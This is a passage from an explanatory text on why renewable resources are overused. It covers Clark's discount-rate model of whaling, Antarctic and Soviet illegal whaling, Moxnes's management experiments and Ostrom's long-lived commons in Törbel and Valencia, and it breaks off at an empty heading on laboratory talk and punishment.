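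Neighbouring stocks have not shared the recovery. Cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence remain critical, and Fagan (2026) reported in November, in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, that the stock off Newfoundland's south coast is at its lowest level in history. Many northern cod fishers now depend on snow crab. The province sold $708 million of snow crab in 2025 and $62 million of northern cod, according to Forward.

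Knowledge was the first of the dependence argument's five conditions to fail in this case. Newfoundland had good reason to want cod in fifty years, and Canada could set the total catch over most of the stock's range. The weight given to later losses became the weak point only in 1989, when scientists had a better estimate, cutting the catch would threaten existing jobs, and little time was left.

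Better technology had made the cod stock harder to estimate. A skipper who buys a better sonar catches more fish that season. A survey ship gains far less from the same equipment because it has to fish in much the same way every year to keep its results comparable. Each improvement in the fleet therefore raised the harvest and, unless the scientists could correct for it, made the fleet's catch rate a worse guide to how many cod were left.

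## Twentieth-century whaling

Canada ruined its cod fishery partly because its scientists overestimated the stock. In *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), Colin Clark argued that even perfect estimates might not save a slow-breeding animal such as the blue whale, because a sole owner might make the most money by killing every one. *Optimal harvesting under annuity and compound interest laws* (2026) credits Clark with first applying optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing the best course of action over time, to renewable resources.

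### Clark's argument

A living whale is a kind of investment. An owner who kills one more whale today can put the money in the bank, where it earns interest at a yearly rate δ. An owner who spares the whale gets a slightly larger stock, which may produce more young. The return on sparing it is the stock's marginal growth rate, the change in yearly growth that comes from having one more whale. For the logistic equation, this is:

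marginal growth rate = r(1 − 2S/K)

If hunting costs almost nothing and the price of a whale never changes, the owner should keep killing whales while the marginal growth rate is below δ, and stop when the two are equal. Solving for the stock gives:

S = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

With a discount rate δ of zero, the best stock is K/2, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. A higher discount rate makes the best stock smaller. Once δ reaches r, the best stock is zero, because even a tiny, uncrowded population grows no faster than r.

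Suppose the ocean can hold 100,000 whales and r is 0.05. A stock of 50,000 then yields 1,250 whales a year. With δ = 0.03, the most profitable stock is 20,000, which yields only 800 a year. By selling the other 30,000, the owner gives up 450 whales a year but earns interest worth 900. Selling the remaining 20,000 would add interest worth only 600 whales a year and end the annual catch of 800, so the owner keeps them.

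With δ = 0.10, the formula gives a negative number, which means the owner should sell every whale. As the journalist Cherfas writes in *The price of whales*, "money multiplies faster than whales". The interest on 50,000 whales would be worth 5,000 whales a year, four times the maximum sustainable yield.

This owner has knowledge, time and full control of the catch. The dependence argument fails because the owner needs only income, which a bank can supply as well as whales can.

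### Hunting costs and rivals

Real hunters have to pay for ships and fuel, and rare whales take longer to find. Suppose that the cost of catching a whale doubles when the stock halves, and that B is the stock at which a whale sells for exactly what it costs to catch. Sparing a whale now has a further benefit, because it makes the others cheaper to find. The owner's rule becomes:

r(1 − 2S/K) + r(1 − S/K) × B/(S − B) = δ

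This is a rearranged form of a condition in teaching notes from Montclair State University, which point out that high enough costs can even push the best stock above K/2. With the same imaginary whales and a break-even stock of 10,000, the results are:

| Who hunts | Whales left if hunting is free | Whales left if B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, δ = 0.03 | 20,000 | 34,000 |
| One owner, δ = 0.10 | 0 | 16,000 |
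| Many rivals, any δ | 0 | 10,000 |

Even an owner who prefers immediate profit to future catches would spare the last whales, because they would cost more to catch than they are worth. Competition does more damage than impatience, since under open access someone keeps hunting until the value of a whale no longer covers the cost of catching it.

Economists have disagreed about how often extinction would be profitable. Sinn (1982) showed that if costs rise in this way, even a species that grows very slowly should survive. Clark had also attached conditions, chiefly that the last animals must still sell for more than they cost to catch. In *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, Struben quotes a stricter threshold from Clark's 1973 article, which says extinction follows if the discount rate is more than twice the population's maximum reproductive rate. Struben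 puts that reproductive rate at about 10 percent a year in the whaling example, so the owner would need a discount rate above 20 percent.

Cropper and colleagues (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, found that when the benefit does not rise in proportion to the catch, a high interest rate justifies extinction only if the stock is already small. However, *Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) quotes an earlier finding that when a population fluctuates randomly, immediate extinction is often the most profitable plan, even at discount rates below the usual threshold.

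Clark's result shows that ownership alone does not guarantee conservation, but it may not explain what happened to the whales, because nobody owned them.

### The Antarctic race

According to *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling* (Clark and Lamberson, 1982), Norwegian whalers introduced ocean-going factory ships in the 1926 season, and the industry grew rapidly. The ships let crews process whales at sea instead of at shore stations. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed about 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic, more than in any season since. By the Second World War, the whaling nations knew that blue whales and humpbacks were depleted, and they had turned mainly to the smaller fin whale.

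Official Antarctic catches of fin whales stayed at around 28,000 a season from the mid-1950s until 1961–62. Four seasons later they had fallen by about 90%. As in the earlier fishery example, steady catches had hidden the stock's decline. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales of all species in the twentieth century.

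Governments had tried to prevent this. Fifteen nations signed a whaling convention in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under the convention, limited the Antarctic catch. It counted the catch in blue whale units, a measure introduced in 1931 to limit whale oil production. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales.

The blue whale unit measured whales by the oil they yielded, so a fleet could fill its quota with any mix of species. This removed much of the protection that rarity would normally give. A fleet that hunted only blue whales would have stopped when they became too scarce to cover the cost of fuel. But fin whales already covered the cost of the voyage, and a crew that happened to meet a blue whale could earn a whole unit from one chase instead of two. Blue whales could therefore keep declining long after they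 had stopped being worth searching for.

The total was also too high. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) reports that the commission's scientists recommended a limit of 14,500 blue whale units in 1954, when the limit was 15,500, but the commission refused to cut it by even 500. Dutch scientists kept disputing the evidence of decline, and in 1958 the Dutch commissioner proposed raising the limit to 16,000. The limit had fallen to 4,500 by 1965–66, after three independent experts had assessed the stocks. The commission did not replace the unit with separate limits for each species until 1971 and 1972. By then, according to Sidney Holt, one of the three experts, hardly any of the whales counted in these units were left.

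The convention prohibited the commission from dividing the limit among nations, so every fleet raced to catch as much as it could before the limit was reached. Commission members called this the "Whaling Olympics". The five main whaling countries began negotiating shares outside the commission in 1958 and took about four years to agree. At one point the talks stalled over ten units for the Netherlands. The Netherlands eventually received a share worth 900 units, although its fleet had caught only 615 the season before and caught 457 the season after.

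Agreed shares of the catch should have weakened the race, because a fleet no longer lost whales to faster rivals. Yet Japan and the Soviet Union kept resisting lower limits through the 1960s. This looks like the behaviour of an impatient owner, and Japan had just spent heavily on other countries' fleets to obtain their quotas. Clark, Clarke and Munro later extended the theory to equipment that is hard to resell, such as whaling ships. Once a company has bought such a ship, another season of hunting costs it only wages, fuel and upkeep. But at least one whaling company was cheating, and a rival that suspected this could also reasonably doubt that sparing whales would benefit it.

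An older whale hunt gives clearer evidence about what an owner of the whales would have done. In *Saving the Whales*, Allen and Keay studied the early Dutch whalers who helped wipe out the bowhead whales of the eastern Arctic. They found that regulation aimed purely at profit could have saved the whales and raised the whalers' incomes. Conservation made financial sense in that hunt, but no whaler could achieve it alone. The race between whalers probably explains most of the Antarctic losses better than impatience does too, although impatience may have made the race harder to stop.

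### Soviet whaling and the plan

In 1959 the Japanese scientist Masaharu Nishiwaki answered fears that the Soviet Union would hunt without restraint by arguing that the country "would not deplete the whale stock on which her industry depended". Over the next two Antarctic seasons, two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. So few remained that shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close.

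The Soviet Union had been whaling illegally since 1948 and sending false figures to the commission's statisticians. The world learned of this in 1993, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, disclosed it at a scientific conference. Biologists who had secretly kept the true records later helped to correct the figures. One of them, Dmitriy Tormosov, had saved more than 57,000 catch forms that the rules required him to destroy. Ivashchenko and Clapham put the total Soviet catch at 534,119 whales, of which the country had not reported 178,726. For some Antarctic species the gap was enormous:

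| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Blue, including pygmy blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, possibly to account for products that had come from protected species.

*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) uses interviews and formerly secret reports to explain why the fleets killed so many whales. State planners gave each fleet production targets. Crews that met the target earned a bonus of 25 percent of their pay, which rose to 60 percent if they beat the target by 20 percent. A captain who fell short risked demotion, and the fleet might not rehire a poorly rated sailor for the next season.

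Planners often based the next target on the last result. In 1961–62 the factory ship Sovetskaya Rossiya had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced 141,939. Its next target was 138,150 tonnes, and it produced 153,985. If a fleet beat its target by a tenth every year and each year's catch became the next target, its catch would nearly double in seven years, regardless of the state of the whale population.

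The planners also used the wrong measure for whaling, judging it like fishing by the gross weight of the catch. This works tolerably for fish, because a processed fish weighs almost as much as a whole one. But much of a whale was waste, and a rotten whale counted for as much as a fresh one. When catcher boats killed more than the factory ship could handle, workers stripped off the blubber and threw away the rest. Sometimes they measured a rotten carcass, recorded its weight and pushed it overboard whole. In 1964 the Dalniy Vostok fleet exceeded its gross weight target by 16 percent but missed its edible blubber target by 19 percent.

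The killing of whales that Soviet fleets could not use helps to distinguish the effect of catch targets from that of competition between fleets. A crew that earns a bonus for the weight of its catch has a reason to kill such whales, while a fleet competing for oil or meat does not. Soviet officials did use the logic of open access to defend the hunt, saying that foreign fleets would kill the whales if they did not.

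The slaughter continued despite scientists' warnings, so ignorance does not explain it either. After the 1961–62 season, the fleet's own scientists wrote that three humpback populations were "almost completely wiped out". In 1967 scientists with two North Pacific fleets predicted that fin, sei and sperm whales would be depleted as other species had been. Officials usually ignored this advice. Tormosov recalled that the fleets carried scientists because "Everyone else had science, so we should too".

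Each factory ship had an inspector to enforce the international rules. The inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the whaling and received the same production bonuses as the crew. In September 1967, after missing its August target, the Dalniy Vostok fleet entered the Okhotsk Sea and killed 126 protected right whales. In their report, the inspectors explained that the fleet could not have met its yearly target within the rules, and described helping to fulfil the plan as part of their main task.

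Some officials objected. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote a 1968 report from the same fleet about two telegrams that arrived together. In one, a deputy minister wrote that hunting undersized whales was unacceptable. In the other, two officials proposed adding 12,000 tonnes to the plan. The inspectors warned the captains, who began avoiding nursing mothers and caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors and the fleet's managers to make sure the fleet met its target.

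It is unclear whether the Soviet Union even made money from this whaling. One history of whaling calculated that Soviet whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy, but the calculation was unknowingly based on the false catch figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham reject the comparison and note that internal reports show profits until the end of the 1960s. But the state itself set the prices on which those profits depended, so the profits are weak evidence that the whaling was worth its cost.

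The owner Clark describes destroys the whales and keeps the proceeds, whereas the Soviet state threw away part of its catch and destroyed much of its own industry's future. Yet most of the people involved were acting in their own interest. A sailor who spared a whale lost part of a bonus, and a captain who spared many could lose command of the ship. Neither would have received anything for the whales still alive ten years later. The state had a long-term interest in those whales, but it paid its employees only for the yearly catch. The size of the stock affected their pay only when whales became too scarce for them to meet the plan.

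Pay for output had similar effects outside the Soviet Union. Some Japanese catcher boats had individual quotas, and their crews earned larger bonuses for larger whales. According to an account that Ivashchenko and Clapham cite, crews killed several whales in a day and delivered only the biggest. One researcher estimated that this hid several hundred whales per fleet.

Outside observers might have exposed the cheating much earlier. Norway proposed putting them on every fleet in the mid-1950s, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed the plan until 1972. Even then, the two countries supplied each other's observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year, distracting the observer for the half hour it took to cut up a carcass.

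### The moratorium and the recovery

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. The largest whales had lost most of their numbers long before then, and Clark and Lamberson note that killing most baleen species, the group that includes blue and fin whales, was already illegal by 1980. The Soviet Union formally objected to the moratorium but stopped whaling in 1987, when its last fleet had become costly to maintain. Norway still hunts under its own objection. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, according to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*. Japan then killed 17,637 whales under special permits before leaving the commission in 2019.

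Some populations have recovered quickly. The humpbacks of eastern Australia, which had fallen to a few hundred in the 1960s, numbered about 24,500 in 2015 and were growing by about 11 percent a year. Humpbacks around the islands of Oceania have recovered much more slowly. In the eastern North Pacific, where Soviet whalers probably killed most of the remaining right whales, there were only about 30, according to a 2011 estimate.

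Antarctic blue whales numbered roughly 239,000 before industrial whaling and a few hundred in the early 1970s. Surveys centred on 1998 gave an estimate of about 2,300, around 1 percent of the original population, growing at about 8 percent a year, though the growth rate is uncertain. By Clark's argument, if that rate is close to r, an owner of the blue whales would have needed a discount rate of at least 8 percent for killing them all to be the most profitable choice, even if hunting had cost nothing.

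## Experiments in which one person manages a fishery alone

In Clark's argument, the owner who kills every whale has calculated correctly, but an owner could also ruin a stock by miscalculating. Real fisheries give little evidence of how often this happens, because competition, politics and poor data usually contribute too. Laboratory experiments can remove the competition by giving each participant sole ownership of a simulated resource, so any overuse must come from that person's own decisions.

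Erling Moxnes, a Norwegian researcher in system dynamics (the study of how stocks and delays shape a system's behaviour), ran several of these experiments. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998), he asked 83 people to each manage their own copy of the same simulated fish stock. Most came from Norway's fisheries sector, including boat owners, regulators and researchers. Each started with an untouched stock, had exclusive rights to it and decided how many boats to buy. On average they built fleets 60 percent larger than the best size and reduced the stock to 15 percent below its best level.

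### Mistaking stock for income

Moxnes blames a misreading of stocks and flows. A stock is an amount that builds up or runs down, such as the fish in the sea. A flow is a rate that changes it, such as yearly regrowth or the yearly catch. Much of what the first boats catch in an untouched fishery is fish that accumulated over many years, but it is easy to mistake for yearly regrowth.

The imaginary stock used earlier, with K = 1,000 and r = 0.4, makes the mistake easy to see. Suppose each boat catches 2 percent of the fish present at the start of the year. Ten boats would hold the stock at 500 and land the maximum sustainable yield of 100. An owner who does not know this starts with two boats and buys two more each year for as long as the catch keeps rising:

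| Year | Boats | Catch | Regrowth | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 960 |
| 3 | 6 | 108 | 36 | 827 |
| 5 | 10 | 150 | 75 | 676 |
| 7 | 14 | 168 | 96 | 529 |
| 8 | 16 | 169 | 100 | 459 |
| 9 | 18 | 165 | 99 | 393 |

The fleet reaches the right size in year 5, but the owner sees no reason to stop expanding it, because the catch has just reached a new high. That catch is 50 percent more than the stock can sustain. The catch first falls in year 9, when the fleet has 18 boats and is 80 percent too large. If all 18 keep fishing, the stock eventually settles at 100 and the catch at 36.

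In *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, Moxnes (2012) reports that the participants' purchases were consistent with a rule like this one. They bought boats when their profits grew. When they should have stopped, profits were large and rising, while their information about the growth of the fish was uncertain. Unlike the imaginary owner, they seem to have restricted their fishing once they had too many boats, which would explain why the stock was only 15 percent too low despite such oversized fleets. Moxnes saw the same combination of too many boats and tight quotas in Norway's real fisheries.

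Boats last for years, so the mistake is hard to undo. Moxnes compares a fleet to a funnel above a glass. Someone who forgets the water still in the funnel closes the tap only when the glass is full, and the glass overflows. Drinkers make the same mistake with alcohol they have yet to absorb. Moxnes and a colleague asked high school students to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre in a simulator, and the students overshot it by 86 percent on average. They seemed to base their drinking only on the current blood alcohol level.

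Moxnes also modeled a single owner who follows the rising-profits rule, and adjusted the model until its catches roughly matched a century of Norwegian herring catches. One mistaken owner could therefore have produced such a record, but the match is weak evidence that this happened, because competing boats could have produced it too.

### An overgrazed pasture

Participants did far worse when they took over a resource that was already depleted. In *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes asked 48 people to set reindeer quotas for West Finnmark, a district in northern Norway where reindeer had badly overgrazed the lichen. Their decisions covered twelve years, and their goal was to earn as much as possible over an unlimited future.

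All the participants erred towards overuse. On average, they earned 29 percent of the maximum possible, and half earned less than 10 percent. The best participant came within 7 percent of the maximum, so it was possible to do well.

A later version of the task is simple enough to check by hand. In *Are advice adhered to?*, Moxnes describes a pasture whose previous owner raised the herd from 1,150 to 1,850 reindeer, while the lichen thinned from 50 to 24.4 millimetres. The participant takes over as owner and has 15 years to reach the largest herd the pasture can feed indefinitely. Moxnes tells participants that 1,000 reindeer eat 4 millimetres of lichen a year, that nobody else uses the pasture, that all measurements are exact and that growth does not vary at random.

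The previous owner's records are enough to calculate how fast the lichen regrows. In the final year, 1,850 reindeer ate 7.4 millimetres of lichen, but it became only 2.5 millimetres thinner, so 4.9 millimetres must have grown back, enough to feed about 1,225 reindeer. Growth peaks at 5 millimetres a year when the lichen is 30 millimetres thick, which is enough for 1,250. The fastest way to reach that thickness is to remove the whole herd for one year, keep 1,056 animals in the second and hold 1,250 from the third. A herd of 1,800 would eat all the lichen in about seven years.

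Moxnes first gave this task to 33 students, who kept an average of 1,701 reindeer in the first year. By the tenth year their lichen averaged 12 millimetres.

Many participants seem to have assumed that the thickness of the lichen depends directly on the current number of reindeer. If that were true, the lichen would stay constant under a constant herd and thicken slightly if the herd shrank slightly. But cutting the herd from 1,850 to 1,600 only slows the decline, because 1,600 reindeer still eat 6.4 millimetres a year, more than grows back. A manager who sees the lichen keep shrinking after such a cut may conclude that the herd was not the problem. Moxnes thought this static way of thinking could explain why participants in the West Finnmark experiment reported frustration, cut their quotas slowly and sometimes changed them in the wrong direction.

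### Information, advice and training

In the West Finnmark experiment, half of the participants received exact figures for how fast lichen regrows at each thickness. They earned 43 percent of the maximum, while the others earned 15 percent. A detailed explanation of how lichen accumulates made no significant difference. Even participants with the figures mostly followed a rule of thumb, cutting quotas when lichen declined. Moxnes suspected that the figures would have helped less if they had been uncertain, as they usually are in practice.

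Because real managers can also ask experts what to do, Moxnes repeated the 15-year reindeer task with 134 students and military personnel and gave each of them conflicting advice from two advisers. One recommended keeping 1,800 reindeer and waiting to see what happened. The other recommended removing the whole herd and rebuilding it gradually, which was the best plan. For some participants, the second adviser was an "activist" who blamed the previous owner's greed. For the rest, it was a "systems analyst" who explained that grazing had exceeded growth.

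| Advice | Average herd in first year | Average lichen in tenth year (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,701 | 12 |
| Wait and see, against the activist | 1,240 | 25 |
| Wait and see, against the systems analyst | 1,450 | 19 |
| Best plan | 0 | 30 |

Advice improved the averages, but only 8 percent of participants followed the good advice exactly, and more than half seemed unaffected by it. The share who lost all their lichen was the same as among students without advice. The activist persuaded people better than the analyst, although only the analyst gave reasons specific to this pasture. The students without advice had taken part in earlier years, so differences between the groups could explain some of the improvement.

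In *Challenges for sustainability*, Moxnes (2023) found that expert advice to act early made management more sustainable when nobody contradicted it. Most of the benefit disappeared when participants also received misleading advice to wait.

Training had a smaller effect. Some students had spent 9 to 15 hours learning about stocks and flows before the reindeer task. Among students who heard the systems analyst's advice, those who had taken the lessons averaged 23 millimetres of lichen in the tenth year, compared with 17 for similar students who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The lessons made no clear difference to students who heard the activist instead.

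Computer models look more promising. In *Do models improve fishery management?* (1998), Brekke and Moxnes gave participants two kinds of model for managing a simulated two-species fishery. Each improved the results, and the two worked better together. In *Do numerical simulation and optimization results improve management?* (2000), the same researchers found that participants without a tool to suggest targets tended to use past observations as targets. Participants also badly misjudged how much the tools were worth, so managers might not choose the help they most need.

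Moxnes (2000), in *Not only the tragedy of the commons*, suggested a simpler remedy: have managers focus on net growth, or regrowth minus the catch. On the overgrazed pasture, this would have been enough to show that the first step was a deep cut in grazing. It helps less in an untouched fishery, where even the best plan begins by catching more than regrows. The owner also has to know when to stop doing so, which requires estimating the most the stock can produce.

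### Owners who take too little

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to overuse resources comes from Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*. They gave 121 people in Italy and the Netherlands sole control of a stock that grew logistically, with a carrying capacity (K) of 1,000 and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 1.5. Participants chose the catch directly up to a hundred times, without having to buy boats. The instructions never mentioned fish, in case pity for the animals affected anyone's choices.

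Hey and colleagues chose a simple task because most earlier ones had been too complex for anyone to calculate the best possible result exactly. The best plan is to catch 500 units immediately, then 375 a year, and everything that remains in the last period, for a total of 38,125. Participants earned a premium of 15 to 20 euros multiplied by the fraction of that total they caught. They did not know the total, so they could not work backwards from the payment to the best plan.

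| What participants knew | Average share of the best total | Participants who usually kept the stock too low |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stock, plus a tool that calculated growth | 87% | 40% |
| Stock to within 25 percent, plus the tool | 73% | 51% |
| Exact stock only | 66% | 35% |
| Stock to within 25 percent only | 40% | 10% |

In three of the four groups, people took too much about as often as they took too little. In the group with the least information, nine in ten took too little. Half of that group caught almost nothing and left the stock near 1,000, where it hardly grows. They may have assumed that a bigger stock always grows faster. Only three of the 121 people wiped out the stock early. All three had the growth tool but an inexact count, and each tried to take slightly less than the count showed, which was more than the actual stock.

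This result is hard to explain by greed alone. People who manage a stock by themselves also misunderstand how it grows, which can lead them to take too little. Whether they take too little or too much seems to depend partly on the stock they inherit. Hey and colleagues' participants started with a full stock, and many kept it too full. Most of Moxnes's reindeer managers, who started with too many animals, kept too many.

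Moxnes's fishery does not fit this pattern, since it also began with a full stock but ended with too few fish. The boats are a plausible explanation, because an owner who has bought a boat has a lasting reason to use it, while a person who chooses the catch directly can correct a mistake in the next period. The imaginary stock of Hey and colleagues also recovered very fast. Without fishing, it could grow from 233 units to 500 in one period, which would take four years at the growth rate in the fleet example. But the tasks differed in too many ways to say yet which difference mattered most.

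### How far the results apply to real fisheries

The stakes in these experiments were small. The winners of the 15-year reindeer task received a symbolic prize, and Hey and colleagues paid participants an average of 11 euros for about an hour's work. Someone whose livelihood depended on the answer would probably spend longer on the arithmetic or hire someone who could do it. Participants also had to learn an unfamiliar simulation without the colleagues and staff a fisheries ministry can consult. This is less of a concern for the fisheries professionals in the 1998 experiment, who knew real fish but still had to learn the computer program.

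Moxnes points out that governments made similar mistakes with far more at stake. After claiming 200-mile fishing zones, as Canada did, many of them subsidised fleets that were already too large. Moxnes calls this a strong indication of misperception, but subsidies also protect jobs and win votes, so a government can pay for too many boats even when it understands the consequences.

The loss of fish in the 1998 experiment was also modest. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its peak, so a stock 15 percent below the most productive level loses very little growth. In the fleet example, a stock of 425 instead of 500 would produce 98 units a year instead of 100. The surplus boats would cost far more than the lost fish are worth. A lone owner of a healthy stock therefore seems much more likely to overspend on boats than to destroy the fish. The West Finnmark results are more worrying, because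 little of the resource was left and participants reacted too slowly to save it.

Hey and colleagues found that participants in all four groups moved closer to the best plan with practice over their hundred decisions. A manager who sets one quota a year would need a century to make that many decisions.

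## Communities that kept a shared resource for centuries

In some villages, many families have shared land for several centuries without ruining it. According to the best-known argument about shared resources, they should have failed. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture herdsmen grazing cattle on a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, which Hardin counted as nearly +1. The extra grazing also harms the pasture, but all the herdsmen share the harm, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, and together they ruin the pasture.

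In a hypothetical example, ten herders share a pasture, and each cow gives 100 − N kilograms of cheese over a summer, where N is the total number of cows. The herders make the most cheese in total with 50 cows, or five each.

| Cows per herder | Cheese per herder (kg) | Cheese for a herder who alone adds one more cow (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 294 |
| 6 | 240 | 273 |
| 7 | 210 | 232 |
| 8 | 160 | 171 |
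| 9 | 90 | 90 |

The first herder to add a sixth cow gains 44 kilograms, and the other nine together lose 45. Once everyone has nine cows, nobody gains by adding another or giving one up. A herder who cuts back to eight makes only 88 kilograms.

Hardin worried mainly about human population growth, and he saw government control and private property as the two ways to protect a commons. *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) objects that he confused open access with a commons that its users govern. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) attributes the problem to users having no right to keep others out, and notes that even two competing users can cause it. In the herding example, two herders would stop at about 66 cows and lose a tenth of the cheese, while ten herders would lose nearly two thirds. *Tragedy revisited* (Boyd and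 Richerson, 2018) calls Hardin's argument "clear and powerful, but wrong", because many village-scale societies have solved such problems without police or courts.

Much of the evidence that communities can keep a shared resource for centuries comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she examined communities that had made and enforced their own rules for at least a hundred years, and in some cases many centuries.

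### The pastures of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families own their grain fields, gardens and hay meadows, but they share the forests and the alp, which is the summer pasture above 2,000 metres. Ostrom took the case from the anthropologist Robert Netting. His *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976) reports that 22 residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to graze cattle on the alp or fell timber, and the existing members decided whom to admit.

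Under a rule from 1517, still in force when Netting wrote, no citizen may send more cows to the alp than he can feed through the winter. Winter hay comes from a family's own meadows, so the size of its private land limits its use of the shared land, and nobody has to measure the grass on the alp. But hay is only a rough guide to how many cows the alp can support. If families grew more hay, the limit would rise even though the alp had not improved. Pasture may already have been short when the village adopted the rule. Three years earlier, people without grazing rights on the village's alps had helped to buy another one some 70 kilometres away.

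Sending too many cows is hard to hide, because herdsmen look after all the cows together and somebody has to count each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the cheese. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half of the fine. Overgrazing also shows quickly, because owners visit their animals on Sundays and worn pasture soon reduces the milk. On St. Matthew, by contrast, the reindeer stayed fat in summer while their winter food disappeared, so their condition didn't reveal the damage.

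The owners contribute work or money, in proportion to the cattle they send, to clear paths, spread manure and rebuild corrals after avalanches. For timber, a forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. A lottery decides who gets which pile, so no team has a reason to make one bigger than the rest.

Ostrom reports that the land has kept its productivity for many centuries. The village also limited the number of people who needed it. Until the nineteenth century, villagers married late, many never married, and many others emigrated.

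### The canals of Valencia

Around the Spanish city of Valencia, canals carry water from the Turia River to some 16,000 hectares of small farms. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules, some of which were probably centuries old. Grazing can reduce next year's grass, but using this year's river water does not reduce next year's rain. The farmers could still ruin the canal system and the peace that let them share it.

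The right to water belongs to particular plots, in proportion to their size. When water is low, which is most of the time, farmers take turns from the head of each canal to its tail. A farmer may take as much water as the crops need but may not waste any. Anyone who misses a turn must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most danger get water first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer can irrigate.

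The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The syndic employs guards to patrol the canal, and farmers waiting for their turn watch both the guards and their neighbours. Every Thursday the syndics meet outside the cathedral as a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas. The court uses no lawyers and rules immediately, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

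Records of fines survive from Castellón, where farmers organised irrigation in much the same way. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. About 42 percent were for trying to get water illegally, and the rest were for harm such as flooding a road. Guards brought two thirds of the cases and farmers brought a third.

Ostrom used these records to estimate how often farmers stole water. About 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year, and the books record about 200 thefts:

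recorded theft rate = 200 / 25,000 = 0.8 percent

The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if they caught only one in ten, farmers resisted the temptation to steal more than nine times out of ten.

The fines were too small to explain this. The rules allowed high ones, but officials charged a few pennies at most. A purely selfish farmer would obey only if:

chance of being caught × fine > value of the stolen water

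If guards caught one theft in four, the fine would have to be more than four times the value of the stolen water to deter thieves. In a dry season, that water might save an entire crop.

The farmers of Castellón knew they depended on their canals, which gave them a good reason to pay for guards. Even so, officials fined them hundreds of times a year, so the guards were still necessary.

### Eight conditions for lasting institutions

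Ostrom compared these communities with others in Spain, Japan and the Philippines. The detailed rules differed widely, but she found eight conditions that the lasting institutions had in common, the last of which applies only to larger systems:

- **Clear boundaries.** Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- **Rules that fit local conditions.** Limits on use suit the place and match what users must contribute in work, materials or money.
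- **A say in the rules.** Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- **Monitoring.** The users keep watch themselves, or the monitors answer to them.
- **Graduated penalties.** A first or minor offence costs little, and repeated or serious ones cost more.
- **Ways to settle disputes.** Users and officials can get a quick, cheap decision nearby.
- **Freedom to organise.** Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
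- **Several levels.** Small groups run local matters within larger organisations.

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that each condition was necessary. She did explain how they could work.

Clear boundaries give people a reason to save some of a resource for later harvests, since even patient villagers have little reason to save what strangers can take. Ostrom wrote that free access could push the discount rate users apply towards 100 percent, which would make next year's grass worth almost nothing to them. Boundaries are not enough by themselves, however, because the ten herders in the example could keep out all outsiders and still end up with nine cows each.

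Monitoring seems to need an explanation too, because the person who keeps watch does the work while everybody benefits. Good rules make that work easy. A Valencian farmer waiting for water, for example, stands near the neighbour who is using it and will notice if that neighbour runs over time. In several of the communities, monitors also keep part of the fines.

Another benefit of monitoring is that users learn whether others are following the rules. Ostrom thought that most users promise to follow the rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as most others do the same. A farmer who watches the canal and sees nobody stealing water learns that it is safe to keep the promise.

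This also helps explain how a fine of a few pennies can work. It stops the offence, shows everyone that thieves get caught and somewhat harms the offender's reputation. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer who was trying to save a crop might cause lasting resentment. In the Japanese villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, penalties for taking from the commons ranged from giving the guard some cash and sake to being banished.

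A guard in the village of Hirano caught thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on a closed commons. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening date too late. The village had them make a donation to the school. People who use a resource every day often know when a rule is wrong. If they can change the rules, they have less reason to break them and can choose ones that are easy to check.

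Nepal provides some evidence that users may damage a shared resource when they lose control of it. After the government nationalised the forests to protect them, villagers who had managed their own forests began to overexploit them. In 1978 the government started to return forests to the villages, with encouraging results. The villagers had depended on the forests throughout, so the change in their rights is a likely cause of the damage.

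### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

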